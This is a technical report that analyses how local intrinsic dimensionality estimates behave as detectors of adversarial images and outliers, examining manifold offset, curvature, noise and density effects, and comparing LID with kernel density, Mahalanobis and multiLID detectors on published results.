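Most of an adversarial perturbation probably becomes distance from the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of letters whose manifold they knew exactly, because a program generated each image from a font, a letter and a few settings such as rotation and scale. They attacked a classifier, then searched for the settings that gave the image closest to each adversarial example, keeping the font and letter fixed. The search nearly always returned the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50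 nearest neighbours.

They concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles, but random noise would too. EMNIST images have 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has on average 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional space. About 97% of the length of a random step would therefore count as offset (calculated here). The result justifies using the perturbation size as h, but it doesn't show that leaving the manifold is specific to adversarial examples.

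Stutz and colleagues also made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, or on a learned approximation of it, by changing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. These were much harder to find. Their offset from the manifold is close to zero, so the formula predicts no rise in the estimate.

We also need the distance between normal images. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) reports an average mean squared difference of 0.0291 per pixel value between 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and their nearest neighbours. This corresponds to a distance of √(0.0291 × 3,072) ≈ 9.5 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, measured 0.1284 with pixel values from −1 to 1. That corresponds to a distance of 9.9 on the 0-to-1 scale, so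 the two measurements agree well.

The largest standard perturbation is therefore less than a fifth of the typical distance to the nearest other image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes a similar comparison, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel value. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031.

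If a perturbation of length h is at right angles to the directions of all k neighbours, it adds h² to every squared distance. This holds whatever the shape of the data, which matters because neighbours 9.5 away are too distant for us to treat the manifold as flat. The logarithm of each ratio r_k/r_i then shrinks by at most a factor of 1 + h²/r_1², where r_1 is the original distance to the nearest neighbour. The LID estimate can therefore rise by at most that factor (derived for this report). For h = 1.74 and r_1 = 9.5, the estimate can rise by at most 3.4%.

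The table applies this limit to the average perturbations that Ma and colleagues reported. For MNIST, it uses a nearest-neighbour distance of 4.3, calculated in the same way from the 0.0232 reported in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*.

| Attack | Mean change, CIFAR-10 | Largest rise in pixel-space estimate | Mean change, MNIST | Largest rise in pixel-space estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
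| Opt | 0.37 | 0.2% | 4.21 | 97% |
| BIM-a | 0.48 | 0.3% | 2.30 | 29% |
| FGM | 2.74 | 8% | 6.26 | 215% |
| BIM-b | 3.39 | 13% | 5.42 | 162% |
| JSMA | 3.64 | 15% | 5.40 | 160% |

The true rises in that experiment should be smaller, because the nearest image in a minibatch of 100 is farther away than the nearest in a full training set. An estimate from 20 neighbours also has a random error of about 22%, so on CIFAR-10 the offset should be almost impossible to detect in pixel space. This fits the lack of any signal at the input layer, where the literal reading predicts a large rise.

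On MNIST, by contrast, the Opt changes are about as long as the distance between neighbouring digits, so the offset could raise the estimate considerably in pixel space. Random noise of the same length should raise it by about the same amount, since it leaves the manifold just as directly. If the offset reading is right, adversarial and noisy digits should both score above normal ones at the input layer, by similar amounts. Ma and colleagues published layer-by-layer results only for CIFAR-10, so their paper doesn't test this.

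The pixel-space calculation doesn't rule out a large offset effect in deeper layers. There, h is the distance from the adversarial activations to the normal ones, and s depends on how tightly the normal activations cluster. A network increases h/s if it amplifies an adversarial change or packs normal images of one class close together. To double the estimate on a ten-dimensional surface, h has to be nearly as large as s. Reaching that ratio in pixel space would take a perturbation more than five times the 8/255 limit, so for a perturbation within the limit, the network would have to increase h/s more than fivefold.

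### Bounds on the LID of a perturbed point

Weerasinghe and colleagues set out to explain theoretically why LID detects adversarial examples. They considered a normal point a, its perturbed version b, and another normal point c. Let d_a and d_c be the distances from b to a and from b to c, and let F be the distribution of distances from b. Their main theorem says that, if d_a is less than d_c,

ln(F(d_c)/F(d_a)) / ln(d_c/d_a + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(d_c)/F(d_a)) / ln(d_c/d_a − η),

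where η is a small positive number. If we ignore η, both bounds are the two-ball formula for dimension, applied to one ball around b that just reaches a and another that just reaches c.

They measured perturbation size by δ, which is d_a divided by the distance from a to c, and concluded that LID(b) is strongly associated with δ. The theorem alone doesn't imply this. As δ grows, the denominator ln(d_c/d_a) may shrink, but the numerator shrinks too, because F(d_a) gets closer to F(d_c). If the data fill an m-dimensional patch evenly and b moves along the patch, F(r) is proportional to r^m and the ratio equals m for every δ (derived here). Any rise in the ratio has to come from a change in the shape of F, such as the change caused by moving b off the patch.

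A second theorem gives a higher lower bound when b moves away from c. It replaces d_c/d_a in the denominator with the smaller number 1/δ, which raises the bound but doesn't guarantee that it still holds. For example, suppose the data fill a plane evenly, a and c are 1 apart, and b is 0.5 beyond a on the line from c. Then d_a = 0.5, d_c = 1.5 and δ = 0.5. By this report's calculation, the bound is close to 2 × ln 3/ln 2, or about 3.2, although the LID at b is 2. Weerasinghe and colleagues call this bound the theorem's most important result, but it can't support the link between LID and perturbation size.

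Their experiments are better evidence. They drew random subsets of 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and chose 50 query points from each dataset. They moved each query point by increasing amounts in the direction an FGM-type attack would choose, and estimated LID with k = 100 or 1,000. The reference point c was the neighbour of rank k/2. As δ increased to 2.5, the average LID estimate rose, and so did both bounds from the first theorem.

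The offset formula predicts such a rise. On a ten-dimensional patch, the neighbour of rank k/2 is at about 0.93s, so a perpendicular step with δ = 1 should give an estimate of about 21, and a step with δ = 2.5 about 76 (calculated for this report). Most of this range is far beyond an ordinary attack. Since c is at least as far away as the nearest neighbour, an 8/255 perturbation on CIFAR-10 has a δ of at most about 0.18, and the average Opt perturbation has a δ of about 0.04. Weerasinghe and colleagues note that their bounds become numerically unstable near δ = 0, but argue that real attacks need larger perturbations than that, which isn't true of the Opt attack.

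They also found that only 5.56% of perturbations on MNIST and 0.65% on CIFAR-10 moved the image closer to c, which they took as preliminary evidence that attacks push images away from normal data. But their first lemma implies that b ends up farther from c whenever δ is more than twice the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of c. In 3,072 dimensions, that cosine is typically about 0.02 for a random direction. A random step with δ = 0.1 would therefore move an image closer to c only about 0.3% of the time, and a step with δ above 2 never would (calculated for this report). The experiment didn't test random directions for comparison, so we can't tell whether the direction of the perturbations contributed anything beyond their length.

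### When the perturbed point has no LID

The theorems assume that LID exists at b and varies continuously around it, which requires F to be positive at all small radii. This is false for a point off the manifold if all the data lie exactly on it. Both bounds are also infinite after a step at right angles to a flat patch, because the ball around b that just reaches a touches the patch only at a, which makes F(d_a) zero.

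Noise in all D dimensions would satisfy the assumption, but the true LID would then be D everywhere. With or without this noise, the theory gives no case in which the true LID rises as a point moves away from the manifold.

Weerasinghe and colleagues say that the conditions often hold in practice, and cite their experiments. But they calculated F by placing a Gaussian bump on each observed distance and adding the bumps up. Gaussian bumps extend to every radius, so this method would give any input, including one far from the manifold, a positive F even at radii with no data.

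In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, Furon (2022) studies how easily an attacker can change search rankings, and relies on a similar assumption. He assumes that F(λr)/F(r) approaches λ^ℓ as r goes to zero, where ℓ is the LID. In his example, the data are Gaussian on a flat surface that passes through the query point, and ℓ equals the dimension of the surface. The limit wouldn't exist if the surface missed the query point. Furon also treats LID as a smooth function of location, on the grounds that a query and its neighbour of a given rank get closer as the dataset grows. A query off the manifold, however, is always at least h away from its neighbours.

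The part of the argument that survives concerns finite radii. For any two radii r1 < r2 at which F is positive,

ln(F(r2)/F(r1)) / ln(r2/r1)

is exactly the average growth rate between them, taken over the logarithm of the radius (worked here). This needs no limit, no continuity and no η. For a point above a patch, the growth rate at a fixed radius r > h is m r²/(r² − h²), which increases with h. So an estimate based on neighbours at real distances should rise as the input moves off the manifold, even if the input has no LID.

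Real estimates always come from finite datasets. Furon compared a theory for infinitely large datasets with 50,000 CIFAR images and 1.2 million ImageNet images, each described by 2,048 network features. The data still showed a small, visible shift from the theory, and his simulations showed a similar shift at a million points. He also found that LID estimates for ordinary CIFAR images were often above 30 when k was 1,000. A value of 30 is therefore not unusual in itself and has to be compared with estimates for normal inputs that use the same features, k and reference set.

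### Curvature and noise

Real manifolds bend, and for an input off the surface the direction of the bend matters. Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius R and the input is at a distance h inside it. A data point at straight-line distance q from the foot is then at distance r from the input, where

r² = h² + (1 − h/R) q².

For an input outside the sphere, the minus sign becomes a plus (derived here). Inside the sphere, the second term shrinks, which makes the distances more nearly equal and raises the estimate. At the centre, all the distances are equal, so the estimate is undefined. With m = 10, h = s and R = 2h, the estimate is about 34 inside the sphere and 18 outside it, compared with 22 for a flat patch. These figures assume that the number of data points within distance q of the foot is proportional to q^10, which is only roughly true on a sphere this sharply curved. Two inputs at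 the same distance from a manifold can therefore get very different estimates.

Curvature seems to matter less for points on the manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* tested eight estimators on five-dimensional spheres with radii from 0.01 to 100, using 1,000 points and, for the maximum-likelihood estimate, k = 100. The radius made almost no difference, as symmetry predicts, because shrinking a sphere shrinks all the distances in proportion. An offset from the sphere breaks this symmetry by adding a second length to compare with the radius. The survey also found that estimates got worse on a deformed sphere whose curvature varied from place to place, so the result for perfect spheres may not carry over to real data.

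Noise has a more direct effect because it gives normal inputs an offset too. Suppose every data point has independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of the D − m directions perpendicular to a patch. The squared distance between two points then grows by about 2(D − m)σ², which hardly varies between pairs when D is in the thousands. A normal input therefore gets about the same estimate as an input with an offset of σ√(2(D − m)) would get in noiseless data. For a ten-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's pixel space, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel value is equivalent to an offset of about 1.6, almost as large as the maximum from an 8/255 attack (calculated for this report).

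In the survey's noise experiment, estimates from all eight methods also tended to rise with the noise. The experiment placed a five-dimensional unit sphere in ten dimensions and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.09. A larger sample does not necessarily help, according to the survey. The offset formula suggests that this is because the noise makes up a larger share of each distance as neighbours get closer along the manifold. Larger neighbourhoods reduce this problem but take in more of the manifold's curvature, a trade-off that the survey calls the "noise curvature dilemma".

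Noise also complicates the test based on adding data. If normal inputs have an effective offset, their estimates will also rise with the size of the reference set, so a rising estimate doesn't prove that an input is abnormal. An adversarial step of length h raises the squared offset from 2(D − m)σ² to h² + 2(D − m)σ², and the test has to detect that difference. In principle, the estimates for both normal and adversarial inputs return to D once the neighbours are close enough for the noise to look evenly spread. But as Binnie and colleagues note, the number of points needed to explore a region fully grows exponentially with its dimension, and no image dataset is large enough to do that in 3,072 dimensions.

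## Does low density by itself raise the estimate?

Low density by itself does not raise the LID estimate, because a density that is even across the neighbourhood cancels out. A density that changes within the neighbourhood can raise it, and such changes are common in sparse regions, where unusual inputs often lie. The offset formula assumed that data fill the patch evenly, but real data thin out towards the edges of a dataset.

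### Why an even density cancels out

If data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly around an input, and the k-th nearest neighbour is at distance r_k, the other k − 1 neighbours are scattered evenly and independently through a ball of radius r_k. For any fraction t between 0 and 1, each of them has probability t^m of lying within distance t·r_k of the input. This probability depends on m but not on r_k, the density or the size of the reference set.

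The estimate uses only the ratios r_i/r_k, so it is statistically independent of r_k. If estimates and nearest-neighbour distances rise together in a real dataset, the cause must be something other than evenly low density, such as an offset, a change in density or a difference in dimension between regions.

The same argument gives the exact sampling error. Each (r_i/r_k)^m is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so minus its logarithm follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The estimate is therefore

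LID estimate = k m / S,

where S is the sum of k − 1 independent exponential variables with mean 1. The average estimate is m k/(k − 2), and its standard deviation is 1/√(k − 3) times that average (worked here). At k = 20, the average is 1.11m and the standard deviation is 24% of it. On a ten-dimensional surface, typical estimates are therefore 11.1 give or take 2.7, however dense or sparse the data are.

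In simulations, the estimates vary about as much as the formula predicts. Thordsen (2025), in *Analysis of High-Dimensional Data in the Context of Intrinsic Dimensionality*, drew 10,000 points from Gaussian, ball-shaped and cube-shaped distributions in 50 and 100 dimensions and computed estimates with k = 100. The standard deviations were between 9.5% and 10.1% of the average estimate, compared with the formula's 10.2%.

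### What a changing density does

Let p be the density at the input, and suppose it varies smoothly around it. The average density over a ball of radius r is approximately

p + r² ∇²p / (2(m + 2)).

∇²p is the Laplacian of p, the sum of its second derivatives in all m directions. It is positive when the density around the input is on average higher than at the input itself. Multiplying this average by the volume of the ball gives F(r), and the growth rate is then approximately (worked here)

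m + r² ∇²p / ((m + 2) p).

A constant slope in density has no second derivative, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The extra points on the denser side make up for the missing points on the other side. Thordsen makes the same point about linear changes in density, and also tested non-linear changes by crowding the points in a ball towards one side. The estimate at the centre rose as the crowding became stronger.

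Density in the outskirts of a dataset often falls by a constant factor per unit of distance, rather than by a constant amount. Suppose the density is p at the input and rises exponentially at rate g towards the bulk of the data, so that it grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) over each distance of 1/g. The density is then about 1.7p higher one such step towards the bulk but only about 0.6p lower one step away from it, so the two changes no longer cancel.

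In three dimensions there is an exact formula. Let z = gr, the radius of the neighbourhood measured in steps of 1/g. The average density over a sphere of radius r is p sinh(z)/z, so F'(r) = 4πr² p sinh(z)/z. Integrating gives

F(r) = (4πp/g³)(z cosh z − sinh z),

and the growth rate is

r F'(r)/F(r) = z²/(z coth z − 1).

For small z this is close to 3, and for large z it is close to z + 1. It has no upper limit, although the data never have more than three dimensions.

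The slope g is the same everywhere in this example, but z varies. Where the data are sparse, the k nearest neighbours are farther away, so r_k is larger and the neighbourhood covers more of the slope. The table compares four inputs, from the densest location to the sparsest, with the same k, reference set and g (calculated here).

| z at r_k | Density at the input, compared with the first row | Growth rate at r_k | LID estimate (large k) |
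|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.02 | 3.01 |
| 1 | 1/40 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1/2,200 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1/11 million | 11.1 | 10.1 |

The estimate is lower than the growth rate at r_k because the growth rate is lower at shorter radii. With an offset, the growth rate is higher at shorter radii, so the estimate is higher than the growth rate at r_k.

Low density raises the estimate only by widening the neighbourhood, and the density has to be very low for the effect to be large. At z = 10, the density on the side of the neighbourhood nearest the bulk is about 22,000 times the density at the input. The same z has a smaller proportional effect in ten dimensions, where the growth rate is 15.8, or 1.6 times the dimension, compared with 3.7 times in three dimensions.

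A Gaussian cloud is a more realistic example, because its slope gets steeper farther out. Take one in ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and an input at distance a from the centre. For small neighbourhoods the growth rate is about

10 + r²(a² − 10)/12.

The correction is negative near the centre, zero at a = √10 ≈ 3.16 (a typical distance from the centre for a point in the cloud), and positive farther out. This approximation is poor for larger neighbourhoods, so the next table uses the exact distribution of distances. Each neighbourhood holds about 0.24% of the data, or 24 of 10,000 points (calculated here).

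| Distance from the centre | Density, compared with the centre | Radius of the neighbourhood | Growth rate at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 8.5 |
| 3.16 (typical) | 1/150 | 2.11 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 1/66 million | 4.08 | 14.1 |

Only about one point in 12,000 lies at a distance of 6 or more from the centre. At distance 6, the density is over 400,000 times lower than at a typical point, but the growth rate is only about 50% higher. The nearest-neighbour distance is nearly twice as large. At k = 20, the random error for a given input is only about 2% for this distance, compared with about 24% for the dimension estimate, so the distance is a much clearer sign of this kind of outlier.

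In the opening example, normal inputs had estimates of about 10 and an unusual one had 40. An outlier in this Gaussian cloud would have to be about 15 standard deviations from the centre to have a growth rate of 40, and its r_k would be about six times the typical value. An offset can produce an estimate of 40 while less than doubling r_k. So if an estimate is several times the normal value but r_k is only moderately larger, this kind of density slope is an unlikely explanation.

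### Outlier scores that use LID

Researchers studying outliers examined how density relates to growth rate before anyone applied LID to adversarial examples. Houle gave a theoretical test that compares the growth rate at a small positive radius with its limit as the radius approaches zero. If the dimension is constant throughout the neighbourhood, a growth rate above the limit means density increases with distance, so the point is an outlier relative to its surroundings, while a rate below the limit means density decreases and the point is an inlier.

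Houle measured the strength of this effect by applying the growth-rate formula a second time, to the growth rate itself. If I(r) is the growth rate at radius r, the score is r I'(r)/I(r), which is positive for outliers and negative for inliers. For a smooth density, the expansion above gives a score of about 2r²∇²p/(m(m + 2)p) (derived here), which has the same sign as the Laplacian ∇²p.

In this theory, an outlier is a point where the growth rate rises with radius, whether or not the rate is high. A point on an evenly filled 40-dimensional surface has a growth rate of 40 at every small radius, so its outlier score is zero. A single LID estimate cannot distinguish that point from one whose growth rate has a limit of 10 and rises steeply with radius. Houle also proves that, under mild conditions, the score goes to zero as the radius does. Outlierness in this sense therefore appears only at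 positive radii, not in the limit that defines LID. At the time, no one had developed an estimator for the score.

*Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (von Brünken, Houle and Zimek, 2015), published the same month, introduced the intrinsic dimensional outlier score (IDOS). IDOS adapts the local outlier factor (LOF), a standard method that compares the density around a point with the densities around its neighbours, by replacing the density estimates with estimates of intrinsic dimension. The implementation in the open-source data-analysis library ELKI, *Class IDOS&lt;O&gt;*, takes two neighbourhood sizes, one for estimating the dimensions and one for computing the score from them.

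Comparing a point's estimate with its neighbours' estimates helps show whether a high value comes from the region or from the point's own position. If the region is 40-dimensional, the neighbours also have estimates of about 40, and the point doesn't stand out. If the neighbours have estimates of about 10 and the point has 15, something about the point's own position is different. The comparison can't distinguish a density slope from an offset from the data manifold, since both raise the estimate at the point more than at neighbours in the bulk of the data. This may not matter for finding outliers, because either one makes the point unusual.

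Von Brünken and colleagues reported substantially better precision than leading outlier scores, especially on large, high-dimensional datasets. This suggests that distance ratios help identify outliers, but not that outliers have extra dimensions around them. In the Gaussian example, an outlier would get a raised score even though every point has the same dimension.

A simpler approach is to use the LID estimate as the outlier score. ELKI's *Class LID&lt;O&gt;* implements a 2018 method of this kind by Houle, Schubert and Zimek, who argued from experiments that LID is a meaningful alternative and complement to density-based scores. To complement those scores, LID only has to catch some outliers that density misses, which it could do by responding to small offsets or to the shape of the density. Serving as an alternative is harder, because LID then has to find outliers well on its own and an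 evenly low density does not change the estimate.

Thordsen is less positive about using LID estimators to detect outliers. Citing the 2018 work, he writes that it is possible but that practical results are "not yet reaching the state-of-the-art". He attributes this to the choice of neighbourhood. Outliers are rare, so nearly all of an outlier's neighbours are ordinary points, and seen from the outlier, they tend to lie within a narrow cone. The estimate at the outlier will probably differ from its neighbours' estimates, but it need not match the dimension of any structure in the data.

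That description fits the density calculations. When the input is far from the bulk of the data, most of its k neighbours lie on the side facing the bulk, at similar distances from the input. Those similar distances make the estimate high, even though the neighbours span a narrow range of directions.

### Unusual inputs with low estimates

The same formulas predict that some unusual inputs, such as those at the edge of a region of data, will have estimates below normal. Thordsen estimated LID at a fixed point while moving a uniformly filled ball, in 10 or 20 dimensions, away from it. The estimate was lower than the ball's dimension when the point was on the ball's surface, and it rose with distance once the point was outside.

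A three-dimensional ball of radius 1 shows why the surface scores low. For an input on its surface, the volume of data within distance r is (2π/3) r³ (1 − 3r/8), and the growth rate is

3 − 3r/(8 − 3r).

For an input on the surface, the estimate is 2.8 at r = 0.5 and 2.4 at r = 1 (calculated for this report). It falls because the surface curves away from the input, so a larger search ball contains a larger share of empty space. An input just inside the surface also has a low estimate, because the search ball extends past the edge as it grows. An input in a sparse border region can therefore have a normal or low estimate, and the estimate is high only for inputs farther out.

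In high dimensions this also affects most ordinary points. In Thordsen's simulations, the estimates averaged 28 to 29 for the three distributions with 50 dimensions and 42 to 46 for those with 100. A neighbourhood of 100 points out of 10,000 is large in such spaces. Even at the centre of a 50-dimensional ball, a neighbourhood containing 1% of the data extends to 91% of the radius (calculated here). Too little data can therefore produce a low estimate.

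Unusual inputs also score low near the centre of a dataset. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud, only about one point in 5,800 lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, so a point there is roughly as rare as one at a distance of 6. Yet the centre has the lowest growth rate in the table, the closest neighbours and the highest density. Points are rare there despite the high density because there is so little volume near the centre.

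Very simple images could behave like this when the reference set consists of complex ones. Suppose the reference images are detailed photographs with the same average brightness, and the input is a plain grey square of that brightness. Its distance to each photograph is that photograph's contrast, b. If the input is instead an ordinary photograph with contrast a and a pattern unrelated to the others, the squared distance is a² + b². The ordinary photograph's detail adds the same a² to every squared distance, which makes its distances more equal than the grey square's.

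With made-up contrasts of 3, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6 for the five nearest photographs, the grey square gets an estimate of 3.7, while a photograph with a contrast of 10 gets 19.7 from the same five neighbours (calculated here). The grey square is also closer to its fifth neighbour, at a distance of 6 compared with 11.7. It would therefore pass a detector that flags high LID estimates or one that flags large nearest-neighbour distances. The example exaggerates the difference, since a real photograph's nearest neighbours usually share some of its pattern. The same could happen inside a network if a plain image produced activations close to the average for the training images.

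Estimates can also be low because an input lies too close to a few reference points. Suppose a faulty camera produces a blank image, and the reference set contains ten nearly identical blanks by mistake. With k = 20, ten neighbours might be at distance 0.01 and ten at distance 5, which gives an estimate of 0.32 (calculated here). Anderberg and colleagues note that an abnormally high concentration of data at a point can also count as an anomaly, although their method looks only for points in unusually sparse regions. A detector would need to flag both unusually low and unusually high LID estimates to catch this blank image as well as a distant outlier.

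## Do these detectors reduce to density or nearest-neighbour-distance tests?

An LID detector does not reduce to a density or distance test, because it uses only the ratios between neighbour distances, while those tests use the size of the distances. The evidence is mixed on whether the ratios detect anything that size would miss. LID clearly beat kernel density in the 2018 experiments, but in a 2025 study it did far worse than nearest-neighbour distance at finding tampered training images.

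Rearranging the maximum-likelihood formula shows how close the relationship is:

LID estimate = 1 / ln(r_k/g),

where g is the geometric mean of the k distances. The estimate compares the distance to the outermost neighbour with the distance to a typical one. A detector that sees only r_k cannot work out the LID estimate, but one that sees both r_k and g already has it (worked here).

Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point have the same mean neighbour distance (0.19) and the same kernel density, but dimension estimates of 1.53 and 4.36 respectively. If the distances follow a power law with dimension m, their mean is m/(m + 1) times the k-th neighbour distance, r_k. This implies an r_k of about 0.31 for the normal point and 0.23 for the adversarial one (calculated here), so a test that flags large k-th neighbour distances would pick the normal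 point.

### Kernel density on real attacks

Ma and colleagues also compared LID and kernel density on real attacks. They trained a kernel-density detector the same way as the LID detector, but with density in place of LID estimates. The table shows the density detector's AUC, with the LID detector's lead in percentage points in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 78.1 (+18.8) | 64.9 (+17.5) | 70.4 (+27.2) |
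| BIM-a | 98.1 (+1.5) | 68.4 (+14.1) | 77.2 (+10.4) |
| BIM-b | 98.6 (+1.2) | 98.7 (+1.1) | 99.6 (+0.2) |
| JSMA | 68.8 (+23.5) | 85.8 (+10.1) | 86.5 (+8.6) |
| Opt | 95.2 (+4.1) | 91.4 (+7.6) | 87.4 (+10.2) |

LID won all 15 comparisons, often by a wide margin, though its lead for BIM-b was never much more than one point.

Part of LID's lead depended on training and testing the detectors on the same attack. When Ma and colleagues trained both detectors on FGM examples and tested them on other attacks, LID's lead on CIFAR-10 fell from 7.6 points to 2.1 for Opt and from 10.1 to 4.2 for JSMA, but stayed at about 13 points for BIM-a.

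Later results on a larger network are much closer. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) reprints a 2021 comparison by Yang and colleagues, which used CIFAR-10 and the WRN 28-10 network. The comparison includes the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average for a class, allowing for how widely that class normally varies in each direction.

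| Attack | Kernel density AUC (%) | LID AUC (%) | Mahalanobis AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.7 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| BIM | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.7 |
| PGD | 94.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| C&W | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.4 |

LID clearly beat kernel density only on FGSM, a one-step attack like FGM, and did slightly worse on PGD and C&W. The Mahalanobis detector, which uses distances but no neighbours, beat both on every attack. But in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on another detector, the Mahalanobis detector led LID by 3.5 points for FGSM on MNIST, trailed it by 8.1 points for PGD, and came within a point of it on the other three attacks.

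The choice of layers can matter more than the choice of statistic. Lorenz and colleagues got AUCs of 74% to 90% when they ran the LID detector on the three layers that Yang and colleagues had used. Switching to 13 other layers raised the AUCs by 10 to 19 points, to between 93% and 99.8%. A comparison between LID and density therefore means little unless both use the same layers.

Kernel density also needs a bandwidth, whereas the nearest-neighbour distance r_k does not. Ma and colleagues found that the best bandwidth ranged from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST. The density detector's AUC depended more on the bandwidth than the LID detector's did on k. A weak result for kernel density therefore doesn't imply a weak result for r_k.

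The 2018 comparison has no nearest-neighbour-distance baseline. Ma and colleagues discuss the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours as a density measure, but they did not test it as a detector. A fair baseline would train logistic regression on each layer's r_k, the distance to the kth neighbour, using the same minibatches and the same k. This would have needed almost no extra computation, because the LID code already computes these distances.

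The earlier softmax example suggests that this baseline might have done well. In that example, a normal image's 20th neighbour was at distance 1.41, while the 20th neighbour of an adversarial image split between two classes was at 0.78. The distance separates the two images as clearly as the LID estimate does, but the adversarial image has the smaller distance, so a test that flags only large distances would miss it. Logistic regression could have used the difference by giving r_k a negative weight.

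### Dimension as a correction to a distance ratio

Von Brünken and colleagues replaced density with dimension in their outlier score. The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) of Anderberg and colleagues still compares densities, but uses LID to calculate the comparison correctly. In DAO, a high LID is therefore a reason to reinterpret distances rather than a warning sign.

Let q be the input under test and o one of its neighbours. F_q(r) is the probability that a data point lies within distance r of q, and F_o(r) is the same probability for o. Balls of equal radius have equal volume, so the ratio of the density at o to the density at q is F_o(r)/F_q(r) for small r.

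Now choose a small probability p. Let r_q be the distance at which F_q reaches p, and r_o the distance at which F_o does. Then F_q(r_q) = p = F_o(r_o), and the density ratio at radius r_q is

F_o(r_q)/F_q(r_q) = F_o(r_q)/F_o(r_o) ≈ (r_q/r_o)^LID(o).

The last step uses the fact that F_o grows roughly as a power of the radius, with the LID at o as the exponent. With N data points and p = k/N, the distances r_q and r_o are approximately the k-th neighbour distances of q and o. Averaging over the k neighbours of q gives

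DAO score = (1/k) Σ (r_k(q)/r_k(o))^LID(o).

A score well above 1 means that q is in a sparser place than its neighbours.

The formula does not include the LID of q itself. The derivation relies on how probability grows around o to get from r_o to r_q, but at q it uses only the radius r_q. The finite-sample formula needs only a distance from q and the LID estimates at q's neighbours, so it still works when q lies off the data manifold and therefore has no LID.

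The exponent can change the score a lot. If r_k is 20% larger at q than at its neighbours, the density at q is 1.44 times lower on a two-dimensional surface but about 38 times lower on a 20-dimensional one (calculated here). The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) uses the same formula with every exponent set to 1, so it gives 1.2 in both cases.

If all points have the same LID, the correction hardly matters for detection. When the neighbours of q also have equal r_k, the DAO score is the SLOF score raised to a fixed power, so both scores rank inputs the same way (worked here). DAO should therefore help only when LID varies across the dataset.

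Anderberg and colleagues tested this on 480 synthetic datasets, each with two Gaussian clusters of 800 points in 32 coordinates. One cluster always had eight dimensions, while the other had between 2 and 32. They labelled about the outermost 5% of each cluster as outliers. When both clusters had eight dimensions, DAO, SLOF, LOF and plain r_k did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO with the maximum-likelihood estimate held steady and the others got worse. Plain r_k declined most, and its AUC fell relative to DAO's by almost one percentage point for each unit of difference.

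Points in high-dimensional regions have distant neighbours even when they are ordinary. With k = 20, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, r_k, is about 4.3 for a point at the centre of a 32-dimensional cluster. It is below 4 for an outlier four standard deviations from the centre of a two-dimensional cluster (calculated here). A single distance threshold low enough to flag that outlier would therefore also flag the whole 32-dimensional cluster.

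A normal image can have both a high LID estimate and a large r_k. If some classes of normal image occupy higher-dimensional regions than others, both statistics will be higher for those classes. DAO corrects for this by comparing each input with its neighbours.

On 393 real datasets, DAO had the best average rank by a wide margin. Its advantage over SLOF was larger on datasets with more variation in LID, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only 0.34. The correlation for its advantage over r_k was 0.14, so variation in LID accounts for about 2% of the differences between datasets in that advantage. The experiment may also overstate DAO's advantage. Anderberg and colleagues reported each method at whichever k from 5 to 100 gave the highest AUC, and DAO had a second setting to vary, the number of neighbours used for the LID estimates. A user without labelled outliers could not choose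 settings this way.

### What the individual distances add

LID estimates average over k neighbours, which discards the pattern of the individual distances. Lorenz and colleagues' method, multiLID, keeps that pattern by giving a classifier the value −ln(r_i/r_k) for each neighbour separately. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, the classifier receives 260 numbers per image instead of 13.

They tested six attacks on five combinations of network and dataset, training on 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images and testing on 400. The plain LID detector did worst on C&W and DeepFool, which both look for the smallest change that causes an error. On ImageNet, its AUC was 62% for C&W and 60% for DeepFool. With a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, multiLID had an AUC of 100% in all 30 tests. Its AUC was still at least 99.8% with logistic regression, so nearly all of the gain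 came from keeping the distances separate.

That gain is hard to attribute to dimension. In the power-law model behind the LID estimate, the evidence about the dimension m depends only on the sum of the logarithms ln(r_i/r_k). Once that sum is known, the individual distances cannot help distinguish a 10-dimensional neighbourhood from a 40-dimensional one (worked here). Within a single layer, any improvement from using the logarithms separately must come from distances that do not follow a power law. Across several layers, the separate logarithms may also contain information about how the neighbourhoods at different layers are related.

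The neighbours closest to the image seem to carry much of this information. Lorenz and colleagues plotted the values for 100 clean and 100 FGSM images, and the clean images had much higher values for their nearest neighbours. Clean images thus tend to have a few neighbours much closer than the 20th, unlike attacked images. Either an offset or moving an image out of a tight cluster would produce this difference.

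In a test by Lorenz and colleagues on one attack, a random forest reached high accuracy using only three neighbours per layer. At k = 3, the LID estimate at a single layer has infinite variance, even on an evenly filled surface (calculated for this report). A detector that works with so few neighbours is probably not measuring dimension.

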